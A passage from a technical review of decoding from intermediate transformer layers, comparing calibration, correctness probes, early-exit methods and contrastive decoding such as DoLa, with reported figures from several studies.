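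| Stopping after a random 1 to 8 applications | 1.069 | 1.029 |

Only training the model to stop at random depths removed most of the overconfidence. Varying the repeats within each block did not help, because the model still ran both blocks every time and never had to produce an output from the first block alone. Training with random stopping also worsened perplexity at full depth, from about 4.2 to 4.9.

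This is strong evidence about the cause in Sona, because the training runs otherwise matched. It also fits Dau and colleagues' measurements of Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter recurrent model originally trained with varying numbers of repeats. The model's fitted temperature stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 whether it ran one repeat or 32.

The experiment did not include a conventional transformer trained to exit at different layers. LayerSkip training exposes the output matrix to intermediate states, so it might reduce overconfidence in a similar way. But BERT's early classifiers made confident errors, so varied training does not guarantee calibrated exits.

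### When an earlier layer scores the last layer's answer

The strongest results in favour of intermediate layers come from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*. They tested eight model families, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen, Mistral and the multilingual model Aya. The questions came from MMMLU, a version of MMLU in 15 languages, and Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants.

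At the last layer, most models were better calibrated in English than in other languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE on MMMLU was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages. For Aya, the figures were 20.7% and 26.8%. Olmo 3 was the only family with a slightly higher ECE in English.

Zhou and colleagues then asked whether an earlier layer could provide a better confidence score for the same answers. If ŷ_L is the answer chosen by the last layer, the confidence at layer l is the probability that layer gives to that answer:

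Conf_l = p_l(ŷ_L)

They compared this number with how often ŷ_L was right. They explain in an appendix that users see only the last layer's answer, so a useful confidence score should describe that answer.

In most languages other than English, this score was best calibrated somewhat below the last of the 32 layers, from about layer 24 in Llama and layer 26 in Aya. In English, Llama's last layer was best calibrated. The table gives the average ECE across languages, in percent, on questions that Zhou and colleagues did not use to choose the layers.

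| Source of the confidence score | Llama, MMMLU | Aya, MMMLU | Llama, Belebele | Aya, Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4 | 24.4 | 17.7 | 15.7 |
| Single best layer | 14.3 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| Average of all layers better than the last | 11.8 | 13.1 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Average of layers chosen for each language | 6.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Choosing layers for each language also sharply reduced ECE on MMMLU in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from 23.5% to 6.1%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the last layers adapt the model's output to English and, in doing so, weaken a confidence signal that the languages share in slightly earlier layers.

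These results do not contradict the overconfidence that Joshi and colleagues found. Suppose the last layer is right on 40 of 100 questions, and on every question an earlier layer gives the last layer's answer a probability of 0.4 and another letter 0.5. The earlier layer has an ECE of zero by Zhou and colleagues' measure, which uses the probability it gives to the last layer's answer. But if the earlier layer's own most probable letter is right on only 10 of the questions, its ECE for that letter is 0.4.

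The choice of measure may also explain why the two studies disagree about Llama 3 in English. Joshi and colleagues found that ECE rises and then falls in the late layers, while Zhou and colleagues found that calibration improves steadily with depth. If an early layer gives the model's final answers almost no probability, and 61% of those answers are right, ECE by Zhou and colleagues' measure is about 61%. It then tends to fall as later layers give those answers more probability. The studies also used different prompts, which may account for some of the disagreement.

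Part of the improvement may come from matching the average accuracy instead of telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama on maths problems that require written solutions, using the gap between the top two token probabilities as the confidence score. In Bengali, where accuracy was only 18%, ECE was 66.0% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23. A layer whose gap stayed near 0.18 for every solution would have just as low an ECE without showing which solutions were right.

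AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, can help separate these possibilities. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. On MMMLU, using the single best layer instead of the last raised AUROC from 64.1% to 71.4% in Llama but lowered it from 68.3% to 66.7% in Aya. The earlier layer therefore helped identify Llama's errors, but in Aya it improved only the calibration.

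Another problem is how the study counts probability. In Chinese, Llama's average confidence at the last layer was 23.2%. If the probabilities of four answer letters sum to one, the largest can't be below 25%, so some probability must have gone to other tokens. The last layer may look underconfident partly because it gives some probability to answers in a different format. The formula for intermediate layers also omits the final normalisation, so differences in the size of the hidden state may affect the comparison. However, Zhou and colleagues report that their main findings held under two other ways of scoring the multiple-choice answers.

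The benefit was also less consistent for written answers. A single layer chosen in advance reduced average ECE from 35.5% to 24.2% on held-out maths problems, but only from 24.4% to 24.2% on open factual questions. English calibration got worse on both tests. Choosing layers for each language lowered the averages further, to 19.1% on the maths problems and 20.8% on the factual questions.

### Probes that predict whether an answer is right

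Researchers train a probe for correctness by collecting the model's answers, labeling each one right or wrong, and fitting the probe to predict the label from the hidden state at a chosen layer. The probe doesn't have to produce a token, so it can use information that the logit lens would not turn into an answer.

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained a separate linear probe at every layer of models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, for each of 16 datasets of questions and programming tasks. The most reliable probes were generally between half and three quarters of the way through the network. In the 32-layer Mistral 7B, layer 17 was best on average.

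At its best layer, a probe on Mistral correctly predicted whether the model's answer was right 76% of the time on TriviaQA, but only 55% of the time on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. Model size made little difference. Among the base Llama models, peak probe accuracy for the 1-billion-parameter version was only about one percentage point below that for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions.

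The probes mostly failed on datasets they had not seen in training, though probes trained on one maths dataset often worked on others. The learned directions were nearly at right angles to each other, so a state could move along one with almost no effect on another probe's score. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a model has several distinct kinds of uncertainty. Since they report accuracy and precision, their results show where information about correctness is easiest to extract, but not whether a probe that outputs 0.8 is right 80% of the time.

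In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) measured the calibration of linear probes trained at every eighth layer of five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using factual, logical and mathematical questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) was typically lowest around layers 16 to 24 and often rose again in the final layers. Probes trained on states from after the model had answered were better calibrated than those trained on states from before, with an average ECE of 0.104 compared with 0.161 on factual questions.

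These layer numbers are approximate, because Kale tested every eighth layer and averaged over models of different depths. Layer 24 is three quarters of the way through a 32-layer model but less than halfway through a 64-layer one. Kale's predictors also did much worse when trained on one domain, such as factual recall, and tested on another, such as maths.

A probe can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose half the answers are right, and a probe gives every right answer a probability of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8. Its AUROC is 100%, but its ECE is 0.45, because the probabilities for the wrong answers are far too high.

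Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found a milder version of this in a 36-layer model trained to forecast news events. They compared several kinds of probe at every layer. Probes at layers 19 to 24 best separated right forecasts from wrong ones. Attention probes, which take a weighted average of the states at different tokens, did this well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes, which record how features of the state vary together across tokens, did it equally well and were much better calibrated.

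The covariance probe at layer 21 had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the probability the model wrote at the end of its forecast. When the model wrote 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. The AUROC was almost identical, at 75.6% for the probe and 75.8% for the written probability, so the probe was better only in calibration.

On competition maths, Sarfati and colleagues found that the advantage depended on the model and the measure. For the standard Qwen3-8B, a probe at layer 18 had an ECE of 0.083, compared with 0.270 for the best alternative. For a version trained to state well-calibrated probabilities, the probe still had the higher AUROC, but after a further statistical correction the stated probability had a slightly lower ECE (0.125 against 0.143).

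Probes on the forecasting model's state at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 76%. Much of what they detect may therefore be how hard the question is for the model. This helps in deciding when to trust an answer, but it does not identify a better one.

### Which kind of calibration matters for sampling

A decoder that samples from an intermediate layer uses that layer's own probabilities, so it matters whether they match how often the layer's tokens are right. The evidence suggests the last layer is better calibrated. The late layers that Joshi and colleagues tested became overconfident on MMLU before the final correction. The shortened networks that Dau and colleagues tested were also overconfident, except where training had prepared the model to stop early.

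Zhou and colleagues' scores are useful for flagging answers that may be wrong. A program could generate an answer with the full model, look up the probability that layer 29 gives it, and warn the user if that probability is low. A correctness probe could also be used this way. Neither method justifies replacing the last layer's tokens with those of layer 29, and a probe can't suggest alternative tokens because it outputs only one number for the whole answer.

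A low ECE would still not be enough to recommend sampling from a layer, because ECE is computed from only the top token. Suppose two layers each give their top token a probability of 0.6 and are right 60% of the time. If one spreads the remaining 0.4 over sensible alternatives and the other spreads it over nonsense, their ECE is the same, but 40% of the tokens sampled from the second layer will be nonsense. The fitted temperature is more informative here because it depends on the probability given to the actual next token, even when that token is not ranked first.

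Correcting the temperature does not make an early layer accurate, because it does not change how the tokens are ranked. At half depth, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a perplexity of about 12,600 on mathematical text, compared with about 2.5 at full depth. The best-fitting temperature lowered the half-depth perplexity only to about 12,100.

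## What happens to accuracy when text is generated from an earlier layer

Generating a whole answer from an earlier layer is harder than predicting one token. Each generated token becomes part of the text that the layer has to continue, so a modest error rate per token can ruin a long answer. Most early-exit systems therefore use a confidence threshold.

### An exit rule with a guarantee

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) gave this rule its standard form in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*. The decoder computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 after each layer. It emits the most probable token from the first layer where the score reaches a threshold λ, or from the final layer if none does. They tried three scores: the gap between the two highest probabilities, the similarity between the layer's state and the previous layer's, and the output of a small classifier trained to predict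 whether the layer's top token matches the final layer's. The probability gap generally let the model skip the most layers.

Schuster and colleagues fill in the stored states of the skipped layers by copying the exit layer's state to each higher layer, which processes the copy with its own weights. To test this in isolation, they used an ideal rule that exits at the first layer whose top token matches the last layer's. On news summaries, it used an average of 1.53 of the model's 8 layers per token and scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model. When they instead copied what the exit layer had already computed for later tokens to look up, the score fell to 23.02, so a poor substitute for the missing states can greatly reduce quality even if every exit is well chosen.

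They also found that a wrong token does more harm near the start of an answer, because more text depends on it. Their threshold can therefore start strict and relax:

λ(t) = 0.9 λ + 0.1 · e^(−τt/N)

Here t is the token's position, N is the maximum length, and τ controls how quickly the threshold falls. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold falls from 0.82 at the first token to about 0.72 at the last.

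The method's main attraction is a statistical guarantee about whole answers. The user chooses a tolerance δ and an error probability ε, and the method looks for a threshold that satisfies

P( E[D(Y_early, Y_full)] ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

D measures how much the early-exit answer differs from the full model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second version limits how much worse the early-exit answers are than the full model's when both are compared with reference answers.

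To find the threshold, the procedure starts with strict values and works down. At each value it generates answers to n calibration prompts and computes their average difference D̄ from the full model's answers. In the simplest version, it accepts the threshold if

e^(−2n(δ − D̄)²) ≤ ε, with D̄ < δ

and stops at the first failure. Suppose δ is 0.10, ε is 0.05, and D̄ is 0.05. With 500 prompts the left side is about 0.08, so the threshold fails. With 1,000 prompts it is about 0.007, and the threshold passes.

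At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.25, the model used an average of 2.62 layers per token for summaries, 1.76 for translation, and 1.03 for short answers to questions about a passage. But these results do not transfer easily to the models discussed so far. Schuster and colleagues used T5, which has one stack of layers that processes the prompt and another that generates the answer. The model can exit early only in the second stack, so a token generated after one layer still depends on all the layers in the first. They also trained every layer in the second stack to predict tokens.

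Newer ordinary models can skip far fewer layers. When Wei and colleagues applied their ideal exit rule to the GSM8K maths problems, it skipped 2.1% of the layers in Llama 2 7B, 0.04% in Llama 3 8B and 4.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Even skipping so few layers lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 21% to 17%.

The guarantee limits the average difference over many prompts like the calibration prompts, so a single answer can differ by more. It also depends on what D measures. If D measures overlapping wording, a long summary with one wrong name counts as almost identical to the correct one.

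### Writing every token from a middle layer

Kaplan tested generation without a confidence threshold. He used a trained readout at layer 12 of a 24-layer model to generate every token, then scored the text with the unmodified model. The text had a perplexity of 178, compared with 1.70 for the model's ordinary output, and stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens.

Much of this happens because each generated token is another chance for an error. Suppose 70% of a readout's tokens are acceptable, meaning they fall within the full model's nucleus. If errors were independent, the chance of eight acceptable tokens in a row would be 0.7⁸, or about 6%. Even if 99% were acceptable, the chance of 200 in a row would be only about 13%.

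Early errors make later ones more likely. Kaplan had trained the readout on text written by the full model, so after a few odd tokens it has to continue a kind of text it has never seen. To test this explanation, he retrained it on 2,494 positions from its own degenerate output, using the full model's choices as the correct answers. The retraining reduced the later errors, lowering perplexity from 178 to 16.0, which supports the explanation. It did not prevent the first mistakes, and the text still stayed coherent for only about nine tokens.

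Running the full network at regular intervals helped less than running it when confidence was low. With half the full model's compute, a fixed schedule gave a perplexity of 14.4, while a confidence threshold gave 3.2. However, the range of thresholds that work well can be narrow. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model extracted facts from short passages with exits at half depth, a threshold of 0.85 gave a perplexity of 4.23. Lowering it to 0.7 raised perplexity to 17.34 and cut the median coherent length from 36 tokens to 8.

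### Fluent answers to arithmetic problems

An answer with low perplexity can still be wrong. Kaplan gave three models sixty short arithmetic problems, first running all of each model's layers and then using a confidence threshold to decide whether to stop at half depth. The table shows how many problems each model solved, with the share of tokens it emitted early in brackets.

| Model | Full model | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
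|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 (55%) | 11 (46%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 (69%) | 34 (57%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 28 (78%) | 40 (74%) |

One problem was to find the miles per gallon of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons. The full model divided 75 by 5 and answered 15. The early-exit version began with a plausible sentence about dividing a total by a number of units, then wrote "Miles: 1000", a number that isn't in the question, and eventually started repeating itself.

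Token agreement did not reveal this. For the 7B model, about 87% of the readout's tokens on arithmetic were acceptable, the highest share for any of the seven kinds of text. A typical response has about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five give the answer. If those five were wrong and all the others matched the full model, agreement would still be 97.5%. The measure can also accept a wrong digit, because the full model's nucleus can include several different digits just before it writes a number.

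Another reason for the gap is that Kaplan measured acceptability at positions in the full model's own answers, where the preceding text was always sound. The measurement did not cover what happened after the early-exit decoder wrote "1000" and had to continue from that number.

Choosing the threshold by token agreement would have lowered accuracy further. On the arithmetic problems, thresholds of only 0.30 to 0.39, far below the two values in the table, were enough for 90% of early tokens to be acceptable. Arithmetic looked safest for early exit because most of the wording around the numbers is formulaic.

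The scoring may slightly overstate the number of wrong calculations. An answer counted as correct if the right integer was among the last three numbers in the text, so a model could have calculated correctly but been marked wrong because it went on to write three more numbers. That would still be a failure of generation, but a different kind from making up a figure, such as a distance of 1,000 miles.

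The larger Qwen model lost less accuracy than the smaller one at the stricter threshold, and the Llama model lost the least while exiting early most often. This somewhat supports the idea that early exit harms larger models less, though model family may matter as much as size. Even in the best case in the table, early exit lost a third of the correct answers.

### Damage to explanations and longer solutions

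Arithmetic problems don't show how much early exit harms ordinary prose. A follow-up paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), used a separate language model to rate whole answers from 1 to 7. It compared each early-exit rating with the average rating of two ordinary answers to the same prompt. Across 220 prompts, the ratings of the two ordinary answers differed by 0.05 points on average, within the margin of error, so the comparison had no detectable bias.

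The early-exit tests used layer 15 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B and a trained map to fill in the missing states. In one version, the full network also recomputed those states exactly every 16 tokens. That version lost 0.7 points on English prose and 2.5 on multi-step maths, where correct answers fell from 19 out of 27 to 6.

A loss of 0.7 points is far milder than collapse after eight tokens. This model was larger and had much better substitutes for the missing states, so generating text from half depth does not always cause the collapse seen in the 24-layer model. The drop in maths shows that text can remain readable after a model has lost most of its ability to solve problems.

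The way tokens are chosen may also affect the loss in accuracy. In an earlier run that always took the most probable token, accuracy fell by an average of 0.59 points with the regular recomputation and 1.05 points without it. Both losses were about twice as large in a second run that used random sampling, but that run also included harder problems, so sampling may explain only part of the increase. Anyone who uses an earlier layer to get varied answers has to sample, so the smaller losses may not apply to them.

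Kaplan also found that a model's certainty about a token predicts whether the token will differ from the full model's choice, but barely predicts how much the difference will harm the answer. Changing a comma to a semicolon is usually harmless, while changing a digit can make the whole answer false. A confidence threshold doesn't distinguish between these changes, so it can reduce the number of changed tokens without protecting the few that matter most.

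### When earlier layers resist false examples

So far, the full model's answer has been more accurate than an earlier layer's. But an earlier layer can be more accurate when the prompt is misleading, because the prompt may lead later layers to a wrong answer.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models a series of labelled examples followed by a new item to classify. The labels were all correct in some prompts and consistently swapped in others, so that positive film reviews, for instance, were labelled "negative". Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to read the models' predictions at every layer.

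Accuracy in the early layers was similar with correct and swapped labels. It then diverged sharply at a "critical layer", rising with correct labels and falling with swapped ones. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. The table gives average percentage accuracy over 14 datasets for the full model and for a version with its later layers switched off.

| Model | Layers kept | Swapped labels, full | Swapped labels, shortened | Correct labels, full | Correct labels, shortened |
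|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Only GPT-J showed a large gain. The gain for GPT-NeoX could be due to chance, since the standard errors are about 1.5 points. Llama 2 7B, however, was more accurate at layer 19 than at the last layer on all 14 datasets with swapped labels.

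For GPT-J, stopping early raised accuracy by 10.3 points when the examples in the prompt had false labels and lowered it by 1.5 points when the labels were true. For a user who can't tell which prompts have false labels, always stopping early improves average accuracy only if more than about 13% of prompts have them.

Much of the harm came from attention heads, the units of a layer's attention part. Switching off only the late attention heads in GPT-J raised accuracy on swapped labels to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the late layers entirely, while switching off the late feed-forward parts left it at 38.0%. Some of the heads copied false labels from earlier examples similar to the new item. Removing five such heads reduced the gap between true and false prompts by 38.9% on average, with negligible effect when the labels were correct. Disabling a few parts of the later layers therefore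 reduced the harm without an early exit.

This is good evidence that an intermediate layer can give better classifications than the last one, but much weaker evidence for generating text from that layer. The models only had to choose among a few labels, and the accuracy measure adjusted for how probable each label was across the dataset. A decoder writing a single open-ended answer has no such list of options and no dataset to adjust by.

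Truth also conflicts with faithfulness to the prompt here. The full model was following the pattern in its examples, which is what a user would want if the labels followed an unusual but intended rule. Bang and colleagues count conflict with the input as hallucination, so by their definition, ignoring the examples could make an answer more hallucinatory while making it more accurate.

### Limiting exits to the upper half

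*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) turned this observation into a decoding rule. The system exits at the first permitted layer whose confidence reaches a threshold. If no layer qualifies, it answers the question without the examples or passage the user supplied. Schuster and colleagues' method instead falls back on the last layer, which the misleading material has already influenced.

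In all four Llama models and on all eight classification tasks that Wynn and colleagues tested, early layers often assigned high confidence to wrong answers. A confidence threshold could not separate good exits from bad ones in those layers, so they did not allow exits in the first half of the network. In a 32-layer model, the earliest exit was layer 16. The limit was still needed in the two models that had received LayerSkip training.

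The threshold comes from the same kind of calibration as before, with a different loss. For each question, the loss is the error with the supplied context minus the error without it:

loss = error(with context) − error(without context)

It is 1 if the context spoils a right answer, −1 if it repairs a wrong one, and 0 if it changes nothing. Schuster and colleagues' procedure would replace the negative values with zero. Suppose the context repairs 20 answers out of 100 and spoils 10. The true average loss is −0.10, a clear benefit, but after the replacement it is +0.10 and exceeds a tolerance of 0.05. Wynn and colleagues instead shift and rescale both the loss and the tolerance ε to fit between 0 and 1:

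loss′ = (loss + 1) / 2 and ε′ = (ε + 1) / 2

This keeps the credit for helpful contexts, so the procedure can accept thresholds that it would otherwise reject.

Average risk stayed within the chosen tolerance in the tests. At a tolerance of 0.05, the classification tasks needed 53% fewer layers on average than with the more cautious calibration method, which sets negative losses to zero. On questions about a passage, the T5-Large model used up to 81.8% fewer layers. Both savings are relative to the more cautious method, not to running the full network.

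The question-answering system rarely ignored the passage, but it did so more often when the passage was misleading (3.0%) than when it was helpful (0.9%). When it ignored a misleading passage, answering without the passage was better than exiting early on 71% of the questions. Because the system still used 97% of misleading passages, most of the protection against them had to come from exiting early.

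The guarantee applies to an average, so helpful contexts can offset harmful ones. Wynn and colleagues found that the risk on false examples alone could exceed the tolerance even when the overall risk did not. They designed the rule for short answers and warn that it may work less well on long ones, where a system could be highly confident about only one or two tokens of a harmful response.

### Leaving only the last few layers

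The most favourable recent results come from near-final layers. *Deeper is Not Always Better* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Guess-Refine-Perturb" sequence. Early layers form rough guesses, and intermediate layers refine them. The final layers can then push the refined prediction towards generic tokens or tokens that post-training has taught the model to prefer. On a difficult science question, for example, the final layers might replace a specific technical term with a common filler word.

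The Confident Decoding method starts at the final layer and searches backwards for a near-final layer with low entropy. In the simplest search of this kind, if the last four layers had entropies of 1.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 bits, the decoder would move back from 1.2 to 0.9 to 0.6, stop there because the next step would raise entropy, and take the token from that layer. The search is deliberately conservative and requires no training.

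Confident Decoding adds less than 2% to the running time and, unlike a decoder that skips layers to save time, leaves the model's normal computation and stored states unchanged. The model can therefore use complete states for all earlier tokens when it generates later ones. This removes one of the main sources of damage in Kaplan's tests, though a wrong token would still affect everything written after it.

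Zhang and colleagues justify the search as an optimal stopping problem, that of deciding when further steps will do more harm than good. Going back a layer avoids some disturbance from the final layers, but it may lose some useful refinement and it adds noise because the output matrix fits earlier states less well. They show that if the noise from reading an earlier layer is limited and the disturbance from post-training dominates what happens in the last layers, their rule filters out the disturbance and has a bounded loss relative to the best possible layer.

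The argument depends mostly on the second condition. If the last layers mainly improve a prediction or lower excessive confidence, the proof does not support leaving them out. Joshi and colleagues found that the last layers of several models did lower excessive confidence on multiple-choice questions. In such a model, the layer with the lowest entropy could be the most overconfident.

The two findings can still both be true. A near-final layer may rank the right token first more often while giving it too high a probability. Accuracy under greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, depends only on the ranking. If the last layer only flattened the distribution, moving back a layer would not change the greedy output, so any gain under greedy decoding must come from changes in the order of tokens.

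The tests covered recent models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss families. In a post announcing *Deeper is Not Always Better*, Xuanming Zhang reports improvements of 6.5 percentage points on the science test GPQA-Diamond and 9.4 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The improvement was up to 22.4% on one difficulty level of Omni-MATH, a collection of competition maths problems, but this is a best result within that subset rather than an average for the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also report gains on HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of very hard questions from many academic fields.

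These gains are large for a change in decoding, and they are evidence against the idea that the last layer is always the most accurate. They do not support exiting in the first third of the network, or even at half depth, because the method relies on refinement by most of the network's layers.

### Factual recall, reasoning and hallucination

GPQA-Diamond and competition maths mix knowledge with reasoning, so better scores there may not mean that a model invents fewer facts. Li, You and colleagues (2026) measure hallucination more directly in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, using TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and FACTOR, which tests whether a model gives a higher probability to true statements than to false variants of them.

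Their method keeps the last layer but weakens some of the layers below it. For each layer l in the upper half, it compares the latest change in the next-token distribution with the previous change:

c_l = cos( p_l − p_(l−1), p_(l−1) − p_(l−2) )

The cosine is negative when a layer reverses the previous layer's change, for example by lowering a token's probability after the previous layer raised it. Li and colleagues treat a strong reversal as a sign of hallucination. If c_l falls below a threshold, they blend the layer's state with the previous layer's state, which keeps only a fraction of what the layer added to the residual stream.

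The fraction is meant to depend on how strong the reversal is, but with the paper's best setting it is always between 0.497 and 0.5. The method therefore effectively halves the contribution of every layer it flags.

On Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 41.7% on the version of TruthfulQA with a single correct option, from 67.5% to 68.6% on the news portion of FACTOR, and from 57.8% to 58.7% on its Wikipedia portion. These gains are small, and Li and colleagues compared settings on TruthfulQA itself, so the best one may look better than it would on new questions. On the version of TruthfulQA with several correct options, three of the other settings did slightly worse than ordinary decoding.

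Changing the first layer that the method was allowed to weaken helps compare recall with reasoning. The table shows the same model's accuracy in percent.

| First layer open to weakening | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 71.6 | 54.9 |
| 4 | 63.8 | 37.2 |
| 8 | 68.4 | 45.3 |
| 12 | 70.6 | 53.1 |
| 16 | 72.7 | 55.4 |

The model lost about 11% of its correct trivia answers but 32% of its correct maths answers when it started at layer 4. Kaplan's tests show a similar difference between prose and multi-step maths. This may be partly because a maths solution has many more tokens where an error can occur, and each step depends on earlier ones.

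Generating from an early layer can also reduce factual recall. Removing the upper half of a model's layers is a much stronger change than weakening a few. Even after LayerSkip training, the Llama models that Elhoushi and colleagues tested lost most of their correct TriviaQA answers when they generated from the middle layer. Earlier layers may not hold a better answer for rarely mentioned facts, since *The Alignment Paradox* reports that intermediate layers do not concentrate probability on them.

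Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA and FACTOR to test how a model scores statements written by someone else, which doesn't measure how many false claims the model would make in its own answers. The study by He and colleagues counted wrong answers in generated text, but the full model had checked the drafts from each layer. Kaplan's judge rated complete answers from an earlier layer and lowered its ratings for factual errors, but also for repetition and missing material, so the ratings don't measure how often the model hallucinated.

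## Whether comparing layers reduces hallucination

An earlier layer that produces poor text may still be useful for comparison. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with a model that has to name the capital of Washington State. Seattle, the largest city, is a plausible guess once a layer encodes that the answer is a city in Washington, but the correct answer, Olympia, depends on a specific fact. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while "Olympia" gains probability in the upper layers. A decoder that favours late gains can therefore choose "Olympia" even if the last layer still ranks "Seattle" first.

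When the 32-layer LLaMA 7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for the tokens in "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" kept changing into the last few layers. Its predictions for function words such as "was", and for phrases copied from the question, hardly changed after the middle layers.

A late change in a model's prediction shows that the upper layers add something, but not that what they add is true. *The Alignment Paradox* identifies the layer from which an answer's first token stays the top prediction. In the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, this was layer 27.3 on average for confident correct answers and layer 28.4 for confident errors. Contrasting layers therefore helps only if true answers tend to gain more in the upper layers than the false answers competing with them.

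### How DoLa chooses a token

For each new token, DoLa applies the model's output matrix to the last layer and to several candidate earlier layers. The candidates are the even-numbered layers in one block of the network, such as layers 0 to 15 or 16 to 31 of a 32-layer model. Layer 0 is the token's embedding, which is the input to the first transformer layer. The block is chosen for each task using a validation set.

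From the candidates, DoLa picks the layer whose distribution differs most from the last layer's. It measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

DoLa then discards every token that has less than a tenth of the top token's probability at the last layer. If M is the chosen layer and L the last one, each remaining token scores

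score(x) = log p_L(x) − log p_M(x)

and a softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. The table applies these steps to a vocabulary of three tokens.

| | Seattle | Olympia | Salem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Layer 24 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Last layer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Last layer divided by layer 16 | 0.63 | 2.42 | 4.00 |
| DoLa | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0 |

DoLa contrasts the last layer with layer 16 because layer 16 diverges from it by 0.074 bits, while layer 24 diverges by only 0.007. The filter removes tokens with a probability below 0.05, including "Salem". Without the filter, "Salem" would rank first with a probability of 0.57, because its probability quadrupled between layer 16 and the last layer, though it started near zero.

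The same rule can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose the question is about the capital of France, and "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 at both layers while "Lyon" rises from 0.02 to 0.10. "Lyon" passes the filter and has a ratio of 5 against 1 for "Paris", so DoLa ranks it higher. This can't happen when the top token has a probability above about 0.91 at the last layer, because no other token can then reach a tenth of that and pass the filter.

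### Results on the first LLaMA models

Chuang and colleagues tested four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The table gives percentages for ordinary decoding first, then for DoLa. The TruthfulQA column gives the share of written answers that a fine-tuned GPT-3 judged both truthful and informative. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR (news) | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
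|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| 13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| 33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| 65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

The gains on TruthfulQA were far larger than those on the other tests, and part of them came from fewer refusals. With ordinary decoding, the 33B model answered "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions, which counts as truthful but uninformative. With DoLa, it did so for only 8.2%. Its truthfulness score fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, so it gave more false answers. Assuming every refusal counted as truthful, the share of true answers among the questions the model did answer rose from about 39% to 53%. DoLa therefore improved the answers, but a user who prefers no answer to a false one would have been worse off because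 the model declined fewer questions.

DoLa's multiple-choice results on TruthfulQA depend on a scoring decision. Chuang and colleagues left out the method's final softmax because that gave higher scores. Without it, DoLa raised the 7B model's share of probability on true options from 40.6% to 63.8%. Including the softmax lowered the share to 52.2%, so the omission accounts for about half of the gain. DoLa also raised how often the 7B model ranked the best answer first, from 25.6% to about 32% with or without the softmax, but this simpler measure changed by about one point or less in the three larger models.

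In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) repeated the multiple-choice test and found somewhat larger gains on the simpler measure. DoLa raised scores on that measure by 9.3 points in LLaMA 7B, about 2 in the larger LLaMA models, 5.3 in Gemma 7B and 4.3 in Mistral 7B. So the improvement is reproducible, at least on questions about common misconceptions.

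It is less clear whether DoLa's gain comes from separating facts from plausible guesses. When Chuang and colleagues always contrasted the final layer with layer 0, the 7B model's share of probability on true options was 61.7%, almost the same as DoLa's 63.8%. For the 65B model, the figures were 63.6% and 64.6%. Layer 0 holds only the token the model has just read, so its prediction can reflect which tokens tend to follow that one but can't be a guess at the answer. Most of the gain may therefore come from discounting common word sequences.

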